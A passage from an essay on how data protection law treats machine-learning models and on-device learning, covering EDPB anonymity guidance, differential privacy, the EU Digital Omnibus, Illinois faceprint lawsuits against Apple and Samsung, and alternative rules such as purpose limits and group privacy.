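The draft confirms that anonymity depends on who holds the data, and that the chance of identification must be insignificant but needn't be zero. A company identifies someone if it can distinguish her from other people so that it can treat her differently, even if it doesn't know her name.

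The EDPB makes several points that weaken Hamburg's argument from effort. It says authorities should be wary of claims that a company has no motive to identify anyone, because motives change and accidents happen. A legal ban normally counts as a reason to think an attack unlikely, but not where there is good evidence that people ignore the ban, and a contractual ban is not equivalent to a legal one. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and quicker, so an attack that took disproportionate effort in 2024 may not do so later.

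Under the draft, if a company is likely to pass data to someone who can identify the people in them, the data are personal for that transfer, and indirectly for the sender too. An operator that installs a leaky model on millions of phones could therefore hardly claim that the model was anonymous just because its own staff had no means of attacking it.

The draft's passage on inference is the most useful for models. Data fail the test if someone can draw a conclusion from them that is about a particular person, could affect her, and depends on her own data rather than on knowledge of people in general. To check the last condition, the draft suggests producing the results twice, with and without her records. If the conclusion can be drawn equally well from both sets of results, it does not depend on her data.

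This is very close to the comparison behind differential privacy. In one of the draft's examples, a bank finds from anonymised loan records that people with certain characteristics tend not to repay, and then judges a new applicant to be a bad risk. The judgement is personal data about the applicant, but it doesn't turn the loan records into personal data. Dwork and Roth treat their smoker in the same way. A model that recognises late-night gamblers could therefore be anonymous even though the score it produces on Anna's phone is personal data about her. Rules on the parameters don't cover that score, so other rules are needed to address the critics' concern about data use.

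### A keyboard with and without differential privacy

Suppose a keyboard has a dictionary of 10,000 words and trains its next-word model on a million phones. Anna Novak lets out her flat and sends every guest the message "The alarm password for Anna Novak's flat is walnut". Nobody else types anything like it.

In plain federated learning, the operator receives Anna's update separately from everyone else's. The signs of the changes can reveal the words "alarm", "password" and "walnut", and the phone's identifiers can reveal who sent the update. It is therefore very probably personal data for the operator. Noise that the server later adds to the total does not change what Anna's phone has already sent. Secure aggregation makes it much easier to argue that the data are anonymous, though an authority would still want to know whether the operator could defeat it with fake phones.

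Without differential privacy, the finished model may have memorised the message. If it has, anyone who types "The alarm password for Anna Novak's flat is" will see "walnut" as the next suggestion. If the operator retrained the model without Anna's phone, nothing would make "walnut" a more likely suggestion than any other word. The model that memorised the message is therefore not anonymous, because the suggestion is about an identifiable person, depends on her data and could help a burglar. Hamburg's point about expertise does not help the operator, because the attack requires only typing.

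Under differential privacy, Anna's phone can change the chance of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, ignoring the tiny δ. Suppose that, without her phone, each of the 10,000 words has an equal 0.01 per cent chance of becoming the top suggestion. The table shows the most her phone could raise that chance for "walnut".

| Epsilon | Largest factor, e^ε | Highest possible chance that the model suggests "walnut" |
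|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| 4.7 | 110 | 1.1% |
| 8.3 | about 4,000 | 40% |
| No differential privacy | no limit | 100% |

The middle rows use the values for Gboard's newer and older English models. The percentages are worst-case ceilings, but they are what can be proved mathematically without further evidence. A footnote in the draft guidelines suggests asking whether the data change someone's belief enough for "an action" to depend on it. A burglar with one attempt at the alarm would be unlikely to act on a 1 per cent chance but might act on a 40 per cent chance. At a value of 8.3, the operator would also need good results from testing the model against attacks. At a value of 1, it would have a strong case from the guarantee alone, provided it can prove that the noise was really added.

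Gboard's guarantee covers one phone, but the legal test in the draft removes all the data about one person, wherever they came from. If Anna's husband and her cleaner send the same message from their own phones, the test covers all three contributions. At ε = 1 the ceiling is still 0.2 per cent, but at ε = 4.7 the guarantee no longer limits anything. An operator could publish an accurate epsilon and still be unable to show from it alone that the model is anonymous for Anna.

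### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as amending the GDPR and the EU's rules on cookies, data sharing and AI to cut businesses' costs. Under the Commission's text, information would not be personal for a company that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could.

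The first part resembles the ruling in the SRB case. The second would have conflicted with the draft guidelines on passing data to others and benefited operators that distribute models. A company that could not extract anything from its own keyboard model could have treated the model as anonymous, even if a skilled attacker among its users could do so.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its own version of the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. It keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Under this version, regulators and the CJEU would still decide whether parameters are personal data.

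The Council did take up another of the Commission's ideas. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), a new Article 88 bis would expressly let companies process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many developers already rely on that basis, but its legality for training has been disputed. If the article becomes law, developers will find it easier to show that their training was lawful, and fewer models will be at risk of an erasure order. Whether parameters count as personal data would still matter for access, erasure and security. People would also keep the right to object that comes with legitimate interest, which the EDPB stressed in its 2024 opinion.

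Privacy groups were angry about the article. In its statement *AI* (2026), the Austrian organisation noyb called the Council's position "digital expropriation" and said it created "massive loopholes for AI". Two weeks earlier, Stroebele Romero (2026) had reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that campaigners saw the clause as a blanket permission. The objection has force because people can most easily refuse when they are asked for consent. But noyb overstates what happened when it says the governments "passed" a change to the GDPR. They agreed on a negotiating position, and the law has not yet changed.

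The European Parliament has not yet adopted its own position. Its political groups disagreed widely in early October, and Cornelißen expects a decision in February 2027. Parliament, the Council and the Commission will then have to negotiate a common text.

### American state law

In August 2024, Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* presented Hamburg's finding as a sign that Europe might treat models more leniently than the United States. California then amended its privacy law, effective January 2025, to state that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The amendment is close to the test the EDPB adopted three months after it passed, and it contradicts Hamburg's view that a model can reproduce someone's details without containing them.

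US states differ from the EU more sharply over when data stop being personal. Under most state privacy laws, a company can treat data as "deidentified" if nobody can reasonably link them to a person, the company publicly promises not to reidentify anyone, and it binds recipients to the same promise by contract. The EDPB's draft guidelines give contracts only a supporting role. A model shared under strict terms of use would therefore be more likely to fall outside the rules in Virginia than in Ireland.

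American regulators have also ordered companies to destroy models without deciding whether the parameters are personal data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, accused the photo app company Everalbum of misleading its users about face recognition. The agency required Everalbum to delete the models it had developed with their photographs, on the ground that the company had obtained the data by deception.

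## Rules aimed at control and use

The order against Everalbum depended on how the company had behaved, and a third position in the debate also starts from conduct. Its supporters think the status of the parameters matters less than who controls a computation and what it is for. In their view, a company that decides what a million phones work out about their owners should answer for that decision, whether the phones send back messages, noisy totals or nothing.

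European law already partly takes this approach. Its main duties fall on the controller, and a company can be a controller without holding the data or being able to read them.

### Controllers without access

The CJEU held in *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018) that joint controllers don't all need access to the data. The case concerned a German education company that ran a page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about them. The company never received any visitor's data, but it could choose which statistics it wanted, such as its audience's ages, occupations or interests. The Court held that in choosing them the company had helped to decide the purposes and means of the processing, which made it a controller jointly with Facebook.

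A month later the Court decided a case about Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland who took notes on the people they met while preaching from door to door. It held that their religious community was a joint controller because it organised and encouraged the preaching, even though the members kept the notes themselves. In *IAB Europe* (2024), the Court held that a trade association could be a joint controller because it had written the standard that advertising companies used to record people's consent, even though it had no direct access to the records. The association was not automatically responsible for what those companies did with the data afterwards.

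An operator of federated analytics partly resembles both the education company and the religious community, because it chooses the statistics and organises the phones that gather them, while the underlying data stay on the phones. Kollnig and Inverarity, writing for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation, distinguish this from hospitals that train a model together. The hospitals choose to collaborate and may share responsibility as controllers. Phone owners usually decide neither the purposes nor the means, so the technology company alone would most likely be responsible. This reading is more convincing than the one Yew and colleagues feared, in which users would be controllers.

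A phone maker is not necessarily the controller of everything its software does. The GDPR doesn't apply to what people do for purely personal purposes, and a company that only supplies a tool is not usually the controller of what its customers do with it. In Gboard, Google's responsibility is more debatable for the "Personalize for you" switch, which serves the phone's owner, than for "Improve for everyone", which serves a purpose Google chose for itself.

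A controller must also assess the danger before using new technology in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, and must consult the regulator if it can't reduce that danger. Kollnig and Inverarity expect many projects that use these techniques on sensitive data to need such an assessment. But the controller writes the assessment itself and has no duty to publish it.

### Rights of access when nobody holds the data

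In each of the CJEU's cases, someone other than the person concerned could read the data: Facebook, the preachers or the advertising companies. Veale points out that the law doesn't anticipate systems in which no controller has access to the data. Even if data protection law applies to such a system, he writes, it "does not always make a lot of sense".

Suppose Anna asks the operator for a copy of everything it has inferred about her, including the score that marks her as a likely gambler. The operator can truthfully reply that it has nothing, because the score is on her phone. The GDPR doesn't oblige a company to collect identifying information just to answer such requests. Anna may also be unable to open the file herself. In one of the American cases about Apple, the plaintiffs alleged that users could not view the face data stored on their own devices without breaking Apple's software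 licence.

An operator could solve part of this problem without seeing Anna's data. It writes the software, so it could add a screen that shows Anna her score, explains what produced it and lets her delete it. The right of access would then require the operator to build a feature on the phone, which regulators could check more easily than a server. Erasure is harder. Anna could delete the score, but Kollnig and Inverarity note that federated learning can't usually be reversed once her phone has contributed.

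They also argue that privacy techniques can make other duties harder to meet. Engineers who can't see the raw data struggle to tell whether a model works badly for some groups, and outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has gradually extended a system to new purposes. A controller must be able to prove that it follows the law, and it has less evidence for this if it can't see the data. Google's public log of approved programs is a partial answer, at least for processing on its servers.

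### The rule about the device itself

Another European rule does not depend on who holds personal data. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, best known for cookie banners, requires a company to get a user's consent before it stores information on her device or accesses information already there. The two exceptions cover what is necessary to transmit a communication and what is strictly necessary for a service she has explicitly requested. In *Planet49* (2019), the CJEU confirmed that the rule applies whether or not the information is personal, and that a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent.

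On-device learning fits this rule well, because the operator stores a model and a training program on the phone, the program reads what the owner has typed, and the phone sends back a result. In its guidelines on the rule's scope, the EDPB takes the view that a company gains access to information on a device when its own software sends back something the device worked out locally. On that view, the rule applies even if the result is only a noisy count.

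A strict reading of the rule would cause trouble for ordinary products. A keyboard needs a dictionary, so storing one is probably necessary for a service the user requested. Training a shared model on the user's typing is hardly necessary for that service, since the keyboard works without it. An operator that turned on shared training by default would therefore break the rule unless users had agreed to it in some other way.

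Veale calls the rights under this directive "quite blunt and broad" and warns that, on a wide reading, almost everything online would require consent. The same rule applies to a count of emojis, a crash report and a search for people's sexual orientation. People already dismiss cookie banners without reading them, and more banners would make it easier to hide a dangerous request among harmless ones.

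A 2025 British law shows how a legislator might narrow the rule by purpose. It lets a service read data on a device without consent to compile statistics on how people use that service, provided that the aim is to improve the service and that users can object. This exception might cover an emoji count, but it would not cover a map of where gay people meet, which has nothing to do with how people use the service.

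### Who has a faceprint that stays on the phone

American courts have had to decide a similar question under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. A company "in possession" of scans of people's faces, fingerprints or voices must publish a policy on when it will destroy them. A company that "collects" or "captures" such data must first explain this in writing and obtain written consent. People can sue a company that violates their rights under the act for $1,000 if it was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally.

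Apple's Photos app groups a person's pictures by who appears in them. To do this, it finds each face and turns it into a faceprint, a list of numbers that distinguishes one face from another. Customers sued Apple over this in 2020. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* that Apple doesn't dispute that it published no retention policy for the feature and obtained no written consent. The parties dispute whether faceprints are biometric data under the Act and whether Apple or the phone's owner has them.

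The customers alleged that they could not remove the app, turn off the scanning or delete the faceprints, which were stored in a database on each device that only Apple could open. Apple replied that the devices belonged to the customers, who could erase them. In *Hazlitt v. Apple Inc* in June 2021, Judge Rosenstengel ruled that possessing something means controlling it or having it at one's disposal, and that the control need not be exclusive. She let the case go ahead. A judge assumes at that stage that the complaint is true, so she did not find that Apple possessed the faceprints.

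An Illinois appeals court ruled the opposite way on Touch ID and Face ID, which unlock Apple's devices with a fingerprint or a face. The plaintiffs accepted that these features were optional, that users could delete the data at any time, and that Apple kept nothing on its servers. In *Barnett v. Apple Inc*, Oden Johnson (2022) held that the plaintiffs' argument "equates the product with the company", because the user captured her own face, using the phone as a tool. The court also found that Apple had not "collected" the data, since the dictionary defines collecting as gathering from many sources into one place, and these data remained on millions of separate devices. Veale sees this weakness in laws built around words such as "collect".

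Oden Johnson distinguished the earlier case partly by saying that Apple had kept the Photos faceprints in its own databases and not on users' devices. But according to the complaint, those databases were on the devices. The real difference was that people could refuse Face ID and delete its data, whereas the Photos customers said they could do neither.

In August 2026 a federal appeals court made that difference matter much less. Samsung's gallery app also groups photographs by face, and its users alleged that they couldn't turn this off. Lee (2026), in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*, wrote for the Seventh Circuit, whose rulings bind the federal courts in Illinois. The court preferred the reasoning in *Barnett* to that in *Hazlitt* and ruled for Samsung, reasoning that control over the software is not control over the data. Lee compared the phone to a camera lucida, a prism artists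 use to trace a sitter's face, because the prism's maker does not possess the portraits.

The comparison leaves out the feature of phones that critics care about most, which is that the maker can use an update to change what the device records or have it send the records back. The maker of a prism can't do either. The judges left some room for this argument by noting that nobody had alleged that Samsung could access, modify or use the face data. The *Barnett* court had likewise found no allegation about what Apple's updates did to Face ID. A complaint with better evidence might therefore succeed, but customers would need to know how the software works before they could sue, and Lee acknowledged that companies know far more about this than customers do.

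In June 2026 Rosenstengel let the Photos case proceed as a class action. According to Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026), it could cover 6.5 million people, with possible damages of 6.5 billion to 32.5 billion dollars. 9to5Mac's *Judge greenlights multi-billion-dollar class action over Apple Photos’ face recognition* lists three classes. One requires only that a device put the person's photograph into a People album. The others involve photographs stored in iCloud, Apple's online storage service.

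On 30 September, Rosenstengel refused to end the case before trial. Apple had argued that it couldn't be responsible for faceprints in iCloud that its encryption prevents it from reading. As Rijo explains, she held that a company controls such data if it can lock, move or delete them. She dropped only the claims about cropped pictures of faces and the class that depended on them. She left for trial the factual question of whether Apple also controls the faceprints that stay on people's devices.

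So a company can control data that it can't read if they are on its servers, but Samsung did not control data on phones that ran its own software, at least on the facts its customers alleged. The test is supposed to be control, but where the data sit still seems to decide most cases. A separate class action about Siri, Apple's voice assistant, fits the pattern. The judges in *Barnett* distinguished the Siri case from the one before them because the Siri plaintiffs alleged that voiceprints had gone to Apple's servers. *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026) reports that a state judge certified the Siri case in January, with a class of 2.6 to 3.9 million users in Illinois.

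If the ability to lock, move or delete data on a server counts as control, the same ability seems to count on a phone, where the maker can do these things through an update. The Photos trial may test this. The European approach avoids the difficulty because it depends on who decided on the processing, and Samsung plainly decided that its app would scan every photograph.

### Purpose limits for models

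The GDPR requires companies to collect personal data for stated purposes and not to use them later in ways incompatible with those purposes. This limit doesn't apply to a trained model if the model is anonymous. *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), by the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the law scholar Hannah Ruschemeier, proposes a purpose limit for the model as well. They worry, among other things, that a company could screen job applicants with a model that in effect estimates their medical conditions. On a phone, such a limit would stop an operator from turning a next-word model into one that detects depression from typing, even if nobody could extract any of the training text from its parameters.

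The proposal deals directly with reuse, which the debate over personal data mostly misses. It helps less against a company whose purpose was bad from the start. An operator that declares it is training a model to find late-night gamblers for a casino, and then does so, has kept to its purpose. Companies can also describe their purposes loosely, such as "improving our services", and a general language model has no single purpose to hold it to. Regulators would need a separate, and probably more important, rule that forbids some purposes outright.

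### Duties to everyone a system affects

Data protection gives rights to the people whose data a company processes. A wider rule would give those rights to system subjects, meaning everyone a system affects, including people whose data it never used. In Lyon's example of marketers who use postcodes, a family could then challenge the bad offers it receives without having to show that a postcode is information about the family.

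The EU's AI Act already works partly this way. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The lender that uses a model on the phone to find desperate borrowers might fall under this ban, whether or not it ever saw their browsing histories.

Such duties can easily grow too large. Purtova, who raised the case of weather data, feared that data protection would become a "law of everything" whose demands nobody could meet. A keyboard model affects everyone who types and everyone who reads what they type. If a company owed each of them an explanation and a right to object, it would either give up or produce another banner. The AI Act keeps its rules manageable by listing practices and uses, but the rules largely don't apply to harmful systems that aren't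 on the list.

### Data cooperatives

Few people have any bargaining power over a company that learns from millions of phones. In a data cooperative, members would let an organisation negotiate for them, as a trade union does over pay. It could read the technical documents, demand a smaller epsilon or a ban on certain questions, and tell its members to withdraw if the operator refused. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 recognises cooperatives of this kind, although members can't give up their individual rights under the GDPR. Daly and colleagues suggest that users could let a trusted organisation choose computations for them, and a cooperative could take on that role.

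In a survey of a million phones, however, a data strike would only make the estimate less precise, whereas a labour strike stops production. In the earlier example, where each phone adds noise at ε = 1, the operator could tell that between 2.8 and 3.2 per cent of owners gamble at night. If nine owners in ten joined a strike and the remaining 100,000 were typical, the operator could still put the figure between about 2.4 and 3.6 per cent.

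A data strike is more effective if the people who withdraw are the ones the operator wants to learn about. An operator studying gambling, for example, would get a badly wrong estimate if most gamblers withdrew. But the cooperative organising the strike would have to know who the gamblers were. If the group were a persecuted minority, the cooperative's list of members would be more dangerous to them than the operator's statistics.

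### Group privacy

Other writers would protect the group itself. *Group Privacy* (2017), edited by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, discusses whether groups have privacy interests beyond those of their members. Floridi has compared people to sardines. Each sardine may think the net is meant for it, but the fisherman wants the shoal, and protecting the sardines one at a time won't keep the shoal out of the net. Differential privacy protects people one at a time, because it hides each phone's contribution but leaves a group of 200 visible.

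It is unclear who could exercise a group's right. A church or an Indigenous nation has leaders who can speak for it, though perhaps not for members who disagree with them. "People who open sports apps after 11 p.m." have no leaders and don't know they are a group, because a model put them together. Groups also differ on whether they want operators to see them. Speakers of a small language may want to appear in the totals so their keyboard improves, and a patients' group may want researchers to count its members.

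Lawmakers can avoid the problem of representation by naming the kinds of group that companies may not sort people into. The GDPR does something similar by restricting the processing of data about health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, and Google kept sensitive categories off its list of advertising topics. Companies may still identify these groups by proxy, for example through a dating app that most of a group's members use.

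### Limits built into the software

A rule can also take the form of software that blocks a forbidden computation. Apple already restricts other companies' apps in this way. Veale describes how the core of the iPhone's operating system checks each request to use a sensor and refuses it if the app lacks permission. An app that asks for the camera without stating a purpose crashes. Since 2021, apps have also had to get the user's permission, through a prompt that Apple designed, before linking her behaviour to what she does in other companies' apps.

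Advertisers predicted enormous losses from that change, but few firms left the market. Most adapted, partly by using the tracking still possible under Apple's system. Veale nevertheless thinks the change has limited some of the worst illegal tracking, because most apps break data protection law and regulators rarely punish them. A block in the operating system takes effect immediately and needs no lawsuit.

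But the operating system's maker sets the limits, and they bind everyone else much more than they bind the maker. Competition authorities have brought cases against Apple partly for this reason. The newer Gboard system has the same problem, because Google itself approves the programs. An independent body could approve them instead, and phones could refuse any computation it had not signed.

That body would still have to judge purposes from code. A program that counts visits to restaurants is nearly identical to one that counts visits to gay bars. If a language model does the sorting, the only difference may be in the prompt, which Google's public log doesn't have to include. The body would need access to the prompts and categories, and the authority to refuse a program even if it has no technical flaws.

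### A map of a city

These rules would apply very differently to Veale's imagined company, which uses phones to list a city's LGBT venues without learning who goes there. Suppose each phone guesses its owner's sexual orientation from her searches, picks the venue she visits most, and adds it to a noisy total.

| Rule | What it would do to the company |
|---|---|
| EU controller duties | Make it responsible for the guesses on the phones, which would normally need each owner's explicit consent |
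| ePrivacy Directive | Require consent to run the program, in the same way as for an emoji count |
| Illinois biometric law | Nothing, since searches and locations are not biometric data |
| Purpose limits for models | Stop it from reusing a model built for travel tips, but not from building one for the map |
| Duties to system subjects | Make it answer to the venues and to customers who don't own a phone |
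| Data cooperative | Let members refuse together, though the map could survive without them |
| Group privacy | Forbid the category, or give an LGBT organisation a veto |
| Limits in the software | Have the phones refuse the program, if somebody other than the company decides |

Existing European rules are stronger here than the debate about parameters suggests. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the CJEU held that data count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, as a spouse's name can. The guess on each phone is therefore sensitive data about an identifiable person, and a regulator has good grounds under *Wirtschaftsakademie* to treat the company as the controller of that data. But the GDPR doesn't restrict selling the finished list if it identifies nobody, so a regulator has to stop the project while it is still running on the phones. The AI Act's ban on systems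 that deduce sexual orientation would not help, because it applies only to systems that use biometric data such as faces.

Requiring explicit consent would not protect people who refuse it. Suppose a bar has 400 regular customers who are gay, and only 80 of them agree to take part. With secure aggregation and noise added once at ε = 1, the company would see a count between about 77 and 83, and the bar would appear on a map of gay venues. The other 320 would face the same danger as if they had agreed. Only measures that can prevent the computation would help them, such as a banned category, a duty to the people affected strong enough to stop a project, or a phone that blocks it.

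Veale sets his example in a repressive state, where most of these rules would fail because a government that wanted the map could repeal them or exempt itself. Software limits might last longer if the people who approve programs worked in another country. But Apple has given in to governments over apps, and a government that can keep a company out of its market could put the same pressure on whoever approves the programs.
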